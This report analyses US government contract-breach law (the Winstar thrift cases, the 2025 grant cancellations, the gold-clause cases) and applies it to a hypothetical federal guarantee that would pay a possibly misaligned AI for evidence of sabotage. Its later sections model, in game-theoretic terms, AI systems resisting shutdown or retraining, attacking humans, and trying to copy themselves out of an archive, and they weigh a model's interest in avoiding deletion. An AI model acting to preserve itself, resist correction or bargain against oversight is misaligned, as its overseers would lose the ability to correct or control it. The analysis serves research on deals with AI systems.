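In April 1999 the judge awarded Glendale about $909 million in two kinds of damages. About $528 million was restitution. He reasoned that Glendale had relieved the government of Broward's debts, which by his calculation exceeded Broward's assets by $798 million. From that figure he subtracted what Glendale had gained from the deal, then added a smaller sum that Glendale had paid the government under the contract.

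The other $381 million was for losses after the breach. Most of it, $335 million, was for the higher cost of borrowing. Glendale had been able to raise money more cheaply than its competitors, and it lost that advantage once FIRREA left it short of capital. The judge called these "wounded bank" damages. Glendale also recovered costs such as higher deposit insurance premiums and the $24 million it spent raising new capital in 1993.

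The Federal Circuit threw out the restitution award. The government had argued that the award should be zero because Glendale never paid Broward's excess debts. Interest rates fell, Broward's mortgages recovered their value, and the gap between its debts and assets closed. If rates had stayed high, both thrifts would probably have failed, and the government would have had to pay their depositors anyway.

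Plager (2001), in *Glendale Federal Bank, FSB v. United States*, disagreed with both sides. The government's promise was clearly valuable, since any sensible banker buying a failing thrift would rather have it than not. But the government had not saved $798 million, because it could have found another buyer for Broward or replaced the managers. Glendale gave the government time, he wrote, and "there is no proof of what in fact it was worth". The court sent the case back for an award based on reliance alone.

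Glendale then asked for more in reliance damages, since there was no longer a restitution award for them to overlap with. The Court of Federal Claims again awarded only $380,787,000, for Glendale's losses after the breach. The Federal Circuit affirmed in 2004, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2005.

The second award is easier to defend, because it paid for costs that Glendale had borne. The first would have reimbursed it for a debt that rising mortgage values had already covered. But the government paid nothing for the time it had gained, which is less satisfactory. Its insurance fund had too little money to liquidate even a small percentage of the insolvent thrifts, so the time must have been worth a lot. Someone could have estimated how much extra cash a buyer would have demanded without the goodwill promise, but Glendale had asked for the whole debt instead.

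### A thrift that recovered little

California Federal (CalFed) had also taken over failing thrifts in 1982 and 1983, and FIRREA stopped it from counting about $390 million of goodwill. It claimed more than $600 million in lost profits, $409 million in restitution, and almost $1 billion for replacing the goodwill with real capital. Some of these claims were alternatives, so it could not have collected all three. The court awarded it $23 million.

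The judge rejected restitution for much the same reasons as the appeal judges in Glendale's case. On replacement costs, he relied on the economist Merton Miller, a Nobel laureate who testified for the government. Miller argued that a company that sells $100 million of shares at a fair price receives $100 million in cash. The old shareholders then own a smaller part of a company that is $100 million richer, so they lose only the fees. CalFed sold more than $400 million of new shares between 1992 and 1994 and paid $23 million in fees.

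CalFed's expert estimated that replacing the goodwill would cost about two and a half times its face value. The judge did not find this credible, because goodwill earns nothing. Clement, Schiffer and colleagues added in the government's Supreme Court brief, *California Federal Bank, F.S.B. v. United States*, that CalFed could invest the new capital and earn a return on it.

Miller's argument is strong as long as the shares sell for a fair price. It would be weaker for a thrift that had to raise money by a regulator's deadline from buyers who knew it couldn't wait.

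The Federal Circuit revived CalFed's claim for lost profits in 2001 because CalFed had produced evidence of particular business deals after the breach. According to the Federal Circuit, CalFed then had another six-week trial, which it also lost, leaving it with the $23 million. Its difficulty was proving that the breach had caused the lost profits. The first trial judge had already written that CalFed may have shrunk because of "prudent management decisions" rather than the breach.

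Glendale recovered about 71 cents for each dollar of goodwill on its books in 1989, while CalFed recovered about 6 cents, although both had lost the same kind of asset under the same law. Glendale fell below the capital requirements in 1992 and could show how that affected its borrowing costs. CalFed replaced its capital and could show only the cost of replacing it. Ordinary contract law gives the same result, since an injured party is expected to limit its losses and can recover those that remain.

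Anchor Savings Bank, the last active claimant, did best of the three because it could identify specific losses. The court found that the 1989 Act had forced it to sell valuable assets at fire-sale prices, according to *Anchor obtains additional damages stemming from savings and loan crisis of 1980's* (2015), an announcement by Jones Day, the law firm that represented Anchor. The court first awarded $356 million and later raised this to $419.6 million. The government ultimately paid $513.6 million, and most of the difference seems to have covered the tax that Anchor's owner would owe on the award. Several other thrifts that proved a breach recovered nothing.

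Delay also makes an award worth less. By statute, the Court of Federal Claims can add interest for the years before judgment only if a contract or an Act of Congress expressly provides for it. The Contract Disputes Act provides for interest on ordinary purchasing contracts, but it didn't cover the thrift mergers. At 5 percent interest, a thrift that lost $100 in 1992 and collected $100 in 2005 received only about $53 in 1992 money. A careful drafter would therefore ask for interest as well as a price per tree.

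### Why claimants get money

No court ordered regulators to keep counting the thrifts' goodwill. In contract law generally, judges order specific performance only when money would be inadequate. Most things the government buys or sells have a market price, so money is usually an adequate substitute. Plager described the parties to a contract as keeping a choice between performing and accepting the consequences of not performing.

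Courts have a further reason not to order the government to perform when an Act of Congress caused the breach, because officials would have to disobey the Act to comply. The thrifts won partly because they did not ask for such an order.

Officials also break agreements when no new law requires it. An order to perform would not then conflict with any Act of Congress, but the statutes on sovereign immunity still limit courts' power to issue one. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people ask federal district courts, the ordinary trial courts, to set aside unlawful agency decisions. Congress waived immunity for such suits in 1976, but only if they seek something other than money damages and no other statute forbids the relief. Courts have long read the Tucker Act as forbidding district courts to enforce government contracts. A claimant can't avoid this by calling a contract claim a challenge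 to an agency decision, because judges look at the source of the claimed right and the relief requested.

The line between money damages and other relief was already hard to draw. In 1988 the Supreme Court let Massachusetts use the Administrative Procedure Act to challenge the federal government's refusal to reimburse it for medical care, even though winning would bring the state money. The Court distinguished compensation for a loss from an order to pay what a statute requires.

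### The cancelled grants

In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled thousands of grants to states, universities and charities, and where to sue became an urgent question. Many recipients went to district courts, which could order an agency to reinstate a grant within days.

In *Department of Education v. California* (April 2025), eight states sued after the department ended nearly all its grants for recruiting and training teachers. A district judge in Massachusetts temporarily ordered it to restore the grants in those states, but the Supreme Court suspended the order by five votes to four. In an unsigned opinion, the majority said that the Administrative Procedure Act's waiver probably did not cover an order "to enforce a contractual obligation to pay money", and pointed to the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract claims against the government. The majority thought the government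 was unlikely to get the money back once it had paid, whereas the states could sue for the money later and had said they could keep the programmes running in the meantime.

Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, noted that the government had not defended the legality of cancelling the grants.

*National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (August 2025) involved much more money. The NIH, the main federal funder of medical research, had ended about $783 million in grants on subjects such as gender identity and racial diversity. After a trial, another Massachusetts judge struck down the cancellations and the internal policy documents behind them. The Supreme Court again split five to four, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett cast the deciding vote on each half of the case. She thought challenges to the cancellations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, and the challenge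 to the policy documents belonged in the district court. A researcher could therefore have the policy declared unlawful and still not get the grant back.

The justices issued both as emergency orders, without oral argument, and ruled only on what should happen while the appeals continued. They predicted that the government would win on jurisdiction but did not finally decide it. Even so, Justice Neil Gorsuch scolded lower courts in the NIH case for failing to follow the first order, and after that few judges felt free to ignore either.

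Appeals courts have followed the orders to different extents. The Fourth Circuit applied the first order within two months, in a suit by nonprofits and cities, and sided with the government again in January 2026. A D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to send a dispute over $16 billion of climate grants to the Court of Federal Claims, but the full court set that decision aside and reheard the case in 2026.

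The First Circuit, which covers Massachusetts, has read the orders more narrowly. In January 2026 it upheld a ruling against an NIH policy that capped the agency's payments towards universities' overheads. The universities and states were challenging a general policy, as Barrett's opinion allowed. The same court later heard the government's appeal in Harvard's suit over more than $2 billion in research funding. The trial judge had decided she could hear Harvard's claim that the government was punishing it for its speech, but thought she had no power over some of its other claims. Law360's *1st Circ. Doubts Harvard Grant Fight Belongs In Claims Court* reports that the appeal judges seemed to doubt that the case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, though judges' questions don't reliably predict their rulings.

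### When money is a poor substitute

Critics of the two orders argue that money can't repair the harm. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting in the NIH case, warned that long studies would lose their value and drug trials would stop well before any court could award compensation. A laboratory that has dismissed its staff can't easily resume an experiment three years later, and trial patients have no contract to sue on.

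The rules on damages make this argument stronger. Suppose an agency cancels a university's three-year, $900,000 grant after paying $300,000. The university loses $600,000 of income but also avoids $600,000 of research costs. Grants are not meant to produce a profit, so its expectation damages are close to zero apart from the cost of closing the project. Unlike Glendale, whose losses appeared in its accounts, the university loses research, which a court has no way to price.

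The Court of Federal Claims may also refuse to hear some of these suits. It has sometimes found that a grant is not a contract within the Tucker Act because the government receives nothing in return. Another statute bars the court from hearing a claim while the claimant has a suit on the same facts pending elsewhere, so a researcher who wants both the policy struck down and the money paid may have to bring one case after the other.

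Barrett answered that Congress designed the system this way, and that people suing the government often have to bring two cases. That is a fair reading of the statutes. Another argument for the orders is that a grant recipient who wins a temporary order can spend the money before the appeal is over, and the government will rarely recover it even if it wins. That risk is real, but the government can bear a temporary loss of money more easily than any other loss, and the orders put the burden of delay on the grant recipient, who is less able to bear it.

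The argument for sending claimants to the Court of Federal Claims is stronger for commercial contracts. The USAID workers in *Danziger* claimed lost pay, which that court can calculate. The argument is weakest for agreements that never had a financial purpose.

### Can Congress take away the remedy?

Glendale could collect because Congress had consented to suits against the government. Under *Lynch*, the 1934 case on soldiers' insurance, Congress can't cancel the government's contracts merely to save money, but it can withdraw that consent. Justice Brandeis added that immunity from suit applies even to claims based on constitutional rights. Without consent to suit, the holder of a valid contract could do little except petition Congress.

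A year later a bondholder won the argument about his contract but recovered nothing. John Perry owned a $10,000 government bond from the First World War that promised payment in gold coin "of the present standard of value", to protect lenders if the government reduced the dollar's gold value. In June 1933 Congress declared such clauses unenforceable, and in January 1934 the president cut the dollar's gold content by about 41 percent. Perry asked for $16,931.25, the number of new dollars equal in gold to 10,000 old ones. The Treasury offered $10,000 in paper money.

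In *Perry v. United States* (1935), Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that Congress can borrow money but can't alter or destroy what it owes. He concluded that the 1933 resolution "went beyond the congressional power" insofar as it overrode Perry's bond. Eight of the nine justices agreed on that point.

Hughes nevertheless held, with four other justices, that Perry was entitled to no more than the Treasury had offered. Damages compensate for actual loss, and Perry had not shown one. By 1934 Americans could not lawfully keep gold coin, export it or sell it freely. If the Treasury had given Perry his coins, he would have had to exchange them for $10,000 in paper. He had not shown that his paper dollars bought any less than the old ones, so Hughes thought another $6,931.25 would be a windfall.

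Henry Hart, a Harvard law professor, wrote that year that the Court had rarely issued a more baffling decision. The obvious complaint is that Perry had no loss only because the government had also outlawed the market in which he could have shown one. Hughes could answer that the ban on holding gold was a valid general law, and would have applied to Perry even if the Treasury had paid him in coin. That is a reasonable argument about causation, but it lets the government break a promise in one law and remove the damages with another.

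Congress used the power Brandeis described after the gold cases. Perry had not proved a loss, but other bondholders might have. In August 1935 Congress withdrew its consent to suits over gold clauses in government securities, and gave holders until the start of 1936 to sue.

It is less clear that Congress could close off suits over every kind of contract. In *Lynch*, the Supreme Court treated contracts as property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes property. In 1987 the Court rejected the government's suggestion that this clause only limits what the government may do and provides no remedy. A claimant barred from suing for breach could therefore try suing for a taking. But courts usually treat a broken government contract as a matter for contract law, and it is uncertain whether a takings claim would succeed.

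Congress also has a reason not to use this power, since lenders and contractors might then trust the government's promises less. It had a strong motive to use it against the thrifts, which were asking for $30 billion over deals that many members considered a mistake. Congress could have withdrawn consent to their suits at any time after 1989, but it left the Tucker Act alone and ten years later appropriated the money to pay them.

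## Could a US government guarantee to an AI system bind later governments?

Some researchers want to offer money or other benefits to AI systems that may be misaligned (have goals that conflict with their developers') in return for honest work and evidence of sabotage. The benefit would arrive years later, so a government guarantee might make the offer more believable. By then, however, the officials who made the guarantee may have left office.

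No court has considered such a guarantee, and there seems to be no published analysis of how the sovereign acts and unmistakability doctrines would apply to one. Any answer, including this report's, is an inference from cases about soldiers, thrifts and oil companies.

### Who could sue?

An AI system could not enforce the guarantee itself, because it isn't a legal person and so can't make a contract or sue. Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024) have written this into statute, according to Tony Rost's essay *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). Under Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024), no governmental entity may grant or recognise legal personhood in AI. The code defines personhood to include the rights of a person "other than an individual", so Utah has also ruled out the kind of personhood that companies have.

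Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in its statutes, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy. In September 2026, Kentucky Representative Adrielle Camuel proposed a similar law that would also stop people from using AI as a shield from criminal liability, according to James (2026), *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*.

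Rost objects that these laws close the question permanently because they have no expiry date and no scientific review. But a legislature can repeal what its predecessors passed, and these laws bind only the states. Congress could let AI systems sue the United States, though it has not.

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AI systems the right to make contracts. Most people working on deals with AI systems look for a human to hold the contract instead. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo 2025) describes a scheme that came out of a discussion with Professor Gabriel Weil. An AI company signs separate contracts with several people whom the AI trusts. The company agrees to pay each person if later checks show that the AI cooperated and would spend the money acceptably. In return, each person agrees to recommend publicly that AI systems work for the company.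 Each person also promises the AI to spend the payment as it asks, but no court would enforce that promise.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris published in the same month, proposes a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The company would pay by donating to the foundation. Most of the money would stay in escrow, held by a third party until people could judge whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The AI would then have to trust the foundation more than the company.

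Both schemes would work in much the same way if the United States made the promise, because a trustee or a named person can sue under the Tucker Act like any other claimant. Nardo suggests choosing some people outside the United States, but a foreign citizen can sue in the Court of Federal Claims only if their own country lets Americans sue its government.

Neither scheme gives the AI much protection against the people who act for it. Beneficiaries normally watch the trustees, and the classical rule required every trust to have identifiable beneficiaries who could enforce it. Crawford (2026), in *Trust Law's Beneficiary Problem*, argues that the rule existed so that somebody with a legal claim could monitor the trustee. The law now allows trusts for animals and for some purposes. Crawford thinks it would most likely allow one to maintain an AI companion forever, but warns that such trusts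 concentrate discretion in the trustees. The founders of an AI's trust could reduce this problem by giving an outside group the power to sue the trustees.

Utah's law probably wouldn't stop such a trust. It lists nonhuman animals alongside AI, and a trust for a pet doesn't make the pet a person.

### A promise to keep a model for twenty years

Suppose that in 2027 Congress authorises the Commerce Department to make an agreement with a trust that three people run on behalf of an AI model. The trust has acquired the rights to the model from its developer. The Department promises to keep a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, for twenty years and to pay the trust $50 million in 2037. In return, the trust lets government researchers study the model and gives them any evidence of sabotage that the model provides.

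The exchange matters because the Supreme Court in *Lynch* protected insurance that soldiers had paid for, but not pensions, which it regarded as gifts. If the trust gave nothing in return, a later Congress could argue that the guarantee was a gift too. The Court of Federal Claims might also decide that the guarantee wasn't a contract.

Assume the agreement meets the requirements for a durable promise: the right official signed it, the statute lets the Department commit the money before Congress appropriates it, and the government has no right to terminate for convenience.

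### A general law on dangerous models

Suppose that in 2032 Congress passes a law requiring every company, university and agency to delete any model that fails a federal safety test, and the trust's model fails.

The trust would first want to save the model, but a suit to do so would almost certainly fail. The Department promised to keep the weights, but it did not promise that Congress would leave the law on AI models unchanged. Under the unmistakability doctrine, a court would therefore read the trust's contract as subject to the new law. California had the same problem when Congress took away its right to leave Social Security.

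Plainer wording might not help. The contract could provide that no later Act requiring deletion will apply to this copy, and the 2027 statute could expressly authorise that clause. The government would still invoke the reserved powers doctrine and argue that no Congress can bargain away the power to protect the public from a dangerous machine. Nobody knows whether the doctrine limits federal contracts. But Mississippi could not bind itself to allow a lottery for 25 years, so a promise to tolerate a dangerous AI model seems a weak case for arguing that the doctrine doesn't apply. A judge who wanted to avoid the question could read the clause narrowly.

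The trust could instead ask for money for the lost weights. The government would then have a fairly good defense under the sovereign acts doctrine, because the deletion law applies to everyone and is the reason the Department failed to keep the weights. If companies and universities hold nearly all the models that fail the test, the law has little effect on the government's own contracts.

The trust's best answer is that the government accepted this risk. Everyone who signed in 2027 knew that Congress might act against dangerous models, because the model's possible danger was the reason for the deal. In *Winstar*, Justice Souter inferred from similar foresight that the agencies had accepted the risk of new capital rules, and the Federal Circuit has mostly followed him on sovereign acts.

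Justice Scalia's approach is harder to apply. The promise to store files resembles the promise to ship Horowitz's silk, and a general law would excuse the government from either. But the trust could have rented storage cheaply itself, so it could argue that it had really bargained for the government's agreement not to destroy the model, much as the thrifts had bargained for a particular regulatory treatment. Both descriptions of the contract are reasonable, and the choice between them would probably decide the claim.

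A trust that won this argument would still have to prove its loss. If the Department had neglected its archive while the trust kept a copy, the loss would be the cost of storage elsewhere, perhaps $20,000 a year. If the law barred everyone from keeping a copy, the trust could not buy replacement storage. The model might once have had a market value, but the deletion law would prevent any sale. Even if the Department had handed over the weights in 2031, the trust would have had to delete them in 2032. John Perry, who sued over his gold bond in 1935, lost for a similar reason.

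The court therefore could not award anything for the weights themselves. The trust might recover what it had spent in reliance on the promise, or the value of the access it gave to government researchers. The AI system's interest in continuing to exist, if it has one, would not affect the award, because damages compensate the party that holds the contract.

The Department could avoid most of this by promising to pay the trust another $20 million if a later Act requires it to delete the weights. This is a risk-shifting promise like the timber company's $40 a tree, so Congress keeps its power and the court doesn't have to value the model. The contract should make the payment due when the law changes, not as a penalty for breach, because courts refuse to enforce penalties.

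The promise to pay the original $50 million is separate, and the deletion law doesn't prevent the Department from keeping it. The government would still owe the money in 2037 unless the contract made payment depend on the model's survival. A drafter could easily add that condition by accident, for example by promising the money "for the model's use".

### A law aimed at the trust

Suppose instead that the 2032 law orders the Department to delete this trust's model and cancels the $50 million, but lets everyone else keep similar models. This law resembles the Guarini amendment, which broke Centex's contract, so neither doctrine would protect the government. The trust would not need an unmistakable promise, and the government could not defend the law as public and general.

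The trust would very probably recover the money, because Congress can't cancel a debt just to save money. Without a clause on interest, though, the trust would lose some of the value through delay.

It would also have a better claim for the weights than under the general law. Other people could still own and sell similar models, so an expert could estimate a price. The court still would not order the Department to keep the model. A judge might order a private party to keep a promise about a unique object, but the limits on suits against the government rule that out here. If the last copy was gone, even a generous award could not buy an identical one. A trust that owned the archived copy might do better in a district court, because it could rely on its ownership rather than on the contract.

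The government's case would be stronger if it had a safety reason for acting against this one model, for example if Congress ordered the Department to delete the model because it had tried to copy itself out of the archive. A court could treat the deletion as incidental to a broader aim, like the order that shut out a single builder in *Conner*. Justice Brandeis also left room in *Lynch* for Congress to override contracts under its police power.

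It is less clear that the same reason would excuse the government from paying. Deleting the model removes the danger it poses, and cancelling the debt also saves the Treasury $50 million. The government could reply that a trust acting for a hostile AI might spend the money on something dangerous, such as copying or rebuilding the model. A judge could test that claim by asking whether Congress had restricted similar spending by other organisations or had only stopped its own payment. Congress could also have addressed that concern by paying the trust but limiting what it may buy.

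### When Congress withholds the money

A later Congress could leave the $50 million out of the budget in 2037, or forbid the Commerce Department to use its funds for the payment, without passing any law about the model.

Neither doctrine would help the government much in this case. Withholding funds doesn't cancel a debt, as the health insurers showed in *Maine Community*. The trust would sue in the Court of Federal Claims for a fixed sum, which is the easiest kind of damages to measure. If no appropriation was legally available to pay the judgment, the Judgment Fund could pay it without another vote in Congress.

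This result could change if the Department promised the money "subject to the availability of appropriations". The trust would then have a weak claim if Congress appropriated nothing. Government lawyers like this phrase because it protects an agency that has made a promise without funds, so the trust's lawyers should treat it as giving the government a right to cancel.

Congress could go further by forbidding the Judgment Fund to pay this judgment, or by withdrawing the government's consent to be sued over guarantees to AI systems. It withdrew consent in 1935 to end the suits over gold bonds. Those bondholders were numerous and could vote, whereas an AI's trust would have only a few trustees to complain on its behalf, and some voters would be glad to see it lose.

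### Money already in the trust

The government could avoid much of this uncertainty by paying the trust in 2027. At 5 percent interest, about $31 million invested then would grow to $50 million by 2037.

If the government only promises to pay the trust, it can keep the money by doing nothing, and the trust has to sue, prove its case and wait. If the government pays in advance, it would have to pass a law or bring a suit to get the money back. The trust would then be defending its own property, which the Fifth Amendment protects, instead of asking for payment under a contract. Withdrawing consent to contract suits would not take any money out of the trust's account. The Supreme Court recognised this practical difference in the 2025 dispute over teacher-training grants, when it suspended an order requiring the government to pay, partly because it was unlikely to recover the money afterwards.

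A general law could still take money back from the trust after the government has kept its promise, as Yankee Atomic found when it had to contribute to the clean-up of uranium plants. Suppose fifty trusts hold money for AI systems and the government funded only one of them. If Congress imposed a 40 percent tax on the assets of all fifty, the courts would probably treat the tax as public and general. The government-funded trust would then lose 40 percent of its money and have no claim for breach.

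State law could also reduce the trust's assets. Crawford recommends time limits on purpose trusts and caps on the resources that people may dedicate to them. A state that adopted such a cap might force a trust of this size to give up part of its assets. The United States would not have broken its promise, because it would already have paid.

*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* describes a similar risk for an AI that holds money in its own account, since people could take whatever it had not yet spent. The essay favours short-term payments that people can't reverse. For a trust, that would mean buying what the AI wants soon after the payment arrives.

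If the government pays the trust in advance, it loses its main safeguard against the AI failing to cooperate. Escrow is a compromise, which a commenter on Nardo's post suggested so that the named people would not be tempted to keep the payment. The commenter noted that the payer would have to put up the money at once. If the government expected to recover the money should the AI cheat, it would still have an interest in the account, and a later Congress could argue that the money remained public until the escrow agent released it.

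That argument would be harder to make if the escrow agent were a private institution, not a government account, and the agreement returned the money only if a named panel found that the AI had broken its side of the deal. Congress could still pass a law to take the money, but it would be interfering with property that the trust was entitled to unless the panel found a breach.

### Can a contract hold the law still?

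The trust's lawyers might try to fix the rules as they stood when the parties signed. OpenAI believes that it did this in February 2026, when it agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work. In OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the company answers a question about what happens if the government changes the law. It says that the contract refers to laws and policies on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so the Department must meet today's standards even if those laws or policies change. (Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.)

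The contract language OpenAI published doesn't clearly support this. The Department may use the system "for all lawful purposes, consistent with applicable law". The system may not direct autonomous weapons on its own where a law, regulation or Department policy "requires human control". If the Department dropped its policy and no law or regulation required human control, the restriction would no longer apply.

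Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that "lawful" means lawful at the time of use. They point out that investors in foreign countries sometimes negotiate "freezing clauses" to fix the law at the date of signing, which would be unnecessary if ordinary references to the law already did so. An OpenAI official replied to a similar question online that the company had "intended it to mean" the law at signing, but this is weak evidence because a court would look at what both parties agreed to.

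OpenAI's best evidence is that the contract cites a Defense Department directive by its date, January 25, 2023. Howard and Versweyveld read the sentence containing that citation as a description of current policy rather than a promise. The word "must" gives OpenAI some support, but the sentence requires testing before deployment, not human control.

Their reading of the words is convincing, but their argument that the government could not freeze the rules even with better wording is weaker. They rely on a 1911 case in which a railroad had promised an injured couple free travel for life. Congress later banned free passes, which made it illegal for the railroad to keep its promise, and the Supreme Court held that the couple could not enforce it. OpenAI is mostly concerned about the reverse, that a later government will loosen the rules. If the law stops requiring human control of a weapon,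 the Department can still lawfully keep a promise to OpenAI to require it.

They also cite *Winstar* for the view that a duty to obey applicable law does not freeze the law. That is a fair account of the plurality's reading of the clause in Statesman's contract, but Statesman still won damages. They doubt that the sovereign acts doctrine would allow a clause freezing the law, but the seven justices in the majority agreed that the doctrine gives no defence when the government has accepted the risk of a change in its laws.

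A freezing clause in OpenAI's contract would restrict what a customer may do with a product. Congress could still pass any surveillance law, and the Department could buy a different product if OpenAI's terms were too strict. The unmistakability doctrine should therefore matter little for such a clause, unless a later Act required the Department to use OpenAI's system in a way the contract forbids.

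On March 2, after public criticism, OpenAI added plainer language stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The Department accepted that this covers commercially acquired personal data. Making that explicit is valuable because the government can interpret existing law in surprising ways. The Defense Intelligence Agency had bought Americans' phone location data without a warrant, according to Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained*, even though an OpenAI official had said that the Pentagon had no legal authority to analyse such data at scale.

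But the new sentence begins with "Consistent with applicable laws". Tillipman (*Military AI Policy by Contract*, 2026) notes that these words could either reinforce the ban or make it depend on laws that the Pentagon interprets. Tillipman also thinks that "intentionally" may allow surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task. OpenAI has not published the full contract, so other clauses could settle some of these points.

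Even with a perfect clause, OpenAI, like the trust, would have trouble proving a loss. If the Department used the system for forbidden surveillance, the people under surveillance would suffer the harm, and OpenAI would still have been paid as agreed. Tillipman adds that contractors' usual remedy is money, which comes only months or years later. The safety systems that OpenAI runs alongside the model offer more practical protection, because they may be able to block some uses as they happen. The trust would gain similar protection by keeping its own copy of the model.

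But the trust would have a harder time enforcing a freezing clause than OpenAI would. A clause that fixed the 2027 law on dangerous models for the trust's copy would prevent Congress from applying later laws to that copy, whereas a similar clause in OpenAI's contract limits a customer. A court would therefore apply the unmistakability doctrine in full to the trust's clause.

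## Would such a guarantee give an AI system reason to rely on it?

The trust could sue in 2037 and would very probably collect its $50 million. But the government wants evidence of sabotage in 2027, so the model must decide, years before any judge looks at the contract, whether to provide it. A model that doubts the guarantee will withhold the evidence, even if the trust's legal case is strong.

Here, words like "decide" and "doubt" describe only an AI system's behaviour. Salib and Goldstein (2026) take the same approach in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, asking whether an AI system responds to incentives and leaving aside whether it is conscious.

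### A promise that costs only one side

Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. A company will want to shut down or retrain a system whose goals conflict with its own, and a system that can reason strategically will expect this and resist. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict as a game in which each side can either hold back or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently.

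| | Humans attack | Humans hold back |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI holds back** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the humans do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if they attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for the humans, so both attack and get 1,000 each, though they could have had 3,000 each. This result depends only on the order of the numbers, not their exact values.

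Suppose the law forbids humans to delete the AI but still lets them make it work for them. In Salib and Goldstein's example, an AI that obeys now gets 1,500 and the humans get 3,500. That is better for the AI than fighting and better for the humans than leaving it alone, so the arrangement could last if the AI trusted it. Salib and Goldstein expect that it wouldn't, because every unit of protection comes out of the humans' share, and a more generous promise therefore gives humans more reason to break it. The arrangement is also sensitive to the payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans could not give the AI the 1,000 it needs without ending up below 3,000.

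The Commerce Department's promise to keep the weights for twenty years has the same weakness. Storing them costs little, but if the model later seems dangerous, officials will see only drawbacks in keeping the promise.

Salib and Goldstein's solution is ordinary trade. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue, they could exchange their work for things they want, such as computing power. Salib and Goldstein assume that each trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side would have more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking, so humans would have a selfish reason to keep honouring the AI's contracts.

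They leave out discounting, the lower value people put on later gains, and suggest that including it would usually just mean more trades. But more trades may not be enough, because if each trade counts for slightly less than the one before, the total has a ceiling. With these payoffs, the ceiling is above 5,000 only if the discount is less than 0.06 percent per trade. At a discount of 5 percent a year, staying below that rate would take at least 80 trades a year. A working AI system could easily make that many, but the trust's model hands over its evidence once and then waits ten years for payment.

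The repeated-trade argument therefore supports the guarantee only indirectly. Once the government has the evidence, it needs nothing more from this model, but it still has a reason to pay if it wants evidence from later models, which could find out how it treated this one.

### What a later government could do

Salib and Goldstein accept that a legislature can abandon rights it has granted. An AI that expects this faces the first game again, where attacking is the better choice. They also consider a government that keeps the rights but taxes AI systems so heavily that the rights become worthless.

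One reply is that voting rights matter less than one might think. American courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies and of immigrants who can't vote in federal elections. Few governments tax these groups so heavily that their rights become worthless, because the country would lose the benefits of dealing with them.

The reply is reasonable, but governments don't always protect their own gains from trade. Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the assets of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign merchants grew reluctant to do business in Portugal, but the Inquisition continued. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds reasons to expect less protection for AI systems than for people. Voters may not care what happens to an AI's property, worry that their own will be next, or expect to gain much from future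 trade with AIs. Unlike AIs, foreigners also have governments that can retaliate on their behalf.

Salib and Goldstein argue that the law would make a difference because the people who would decide an AI's fate are company managers, police officers and judges, who work under domestic law and usually follow it. A judge is unlikely to enforce an AI's contract against the written law just because doing so would be wise. This argument can hold even if, as some scholars of international relations think, states obey international law only when it suits them. The legal scholar Robert Ellickson found that neighbours in close-knit communities settle disputes mostly by informal norms, but such norms work best among people who deal with each other repeatedly, and an economy full of AI systems would mostly consist of strangers.

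They then suppose the sceptic is right that law can't change either side's payoffs. Once long-run trade is possible, peace and war are both stable, and each side should do whatever it expects the other to do. A law that gives AI systems rights can still shape their expectations. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, the AI should trade unless it puts the chance of a human attack above 83 percent. If trade is worth only 5,001, a one in a thousand chance is enough to make attacking better. So the law's power to coordinate expectations matters most when peace is only slightly better than a successful attack.

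A federal guarantee could provide some of this reassurance, because Congress would have to authorise it openly and pass another law to cancel it. But cancelling it might not attract much attention, since the cancelling clause could be as short as the 1933 one on soldiers' insurance.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, doubts that trade can keep the peace for long. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about humans will leave them no more than their leverage is worth, meaning the share of the AI's output that depends on human help plus the damage humans could do in a conflict. If human help produces 30 percent of the output and humans can do no damage, they can expect at most 30 percent of the resources. Salib and Goldstein agree that a sufficiently powerful AI would have no reason to trade, though they think human work could stay useful to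 AIs long after AIs are better than humans at every task.

Mohseni concludes that humans should get commitments from AI systems while humans still have leverage. By the same reasoning, a model dealing with the government should get commitments from it before handing over the evidence, when the model has most of its leverage.

### When damages are enough

Suppose the government offers the same guarantee to two models. One acts to increase the trust's money, and the other acts to avoid deletion. Each can refuse and keep its evidence hidden, which is worth 60 percent as much to it as a promise that the government is certain to keep. If a later government breaks the promise, the trust sues and recovers 80 percent of the money on average, allowing for lost interest and the chance of losing the case, but the award can't bring back a deleted model.

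The table shows what the guarantee is worth to each model, as a percentage of the value of a promise that is certain to be kept. The third column assumes that half the time the government breaks its promise, Congress also withdraws its consent to be sued, as it did with the gold bondholders in 1935.

| Chance that the government breaks its promise | Values money, courts stay open | Values money, courts may close | Values not being deleted |
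|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98 | 94 | 90 |
| 25% | 95 | 85 | 75 |
| 50% | 90 | 70 | 50 |
| 75% | 85 | 55 | 25 |

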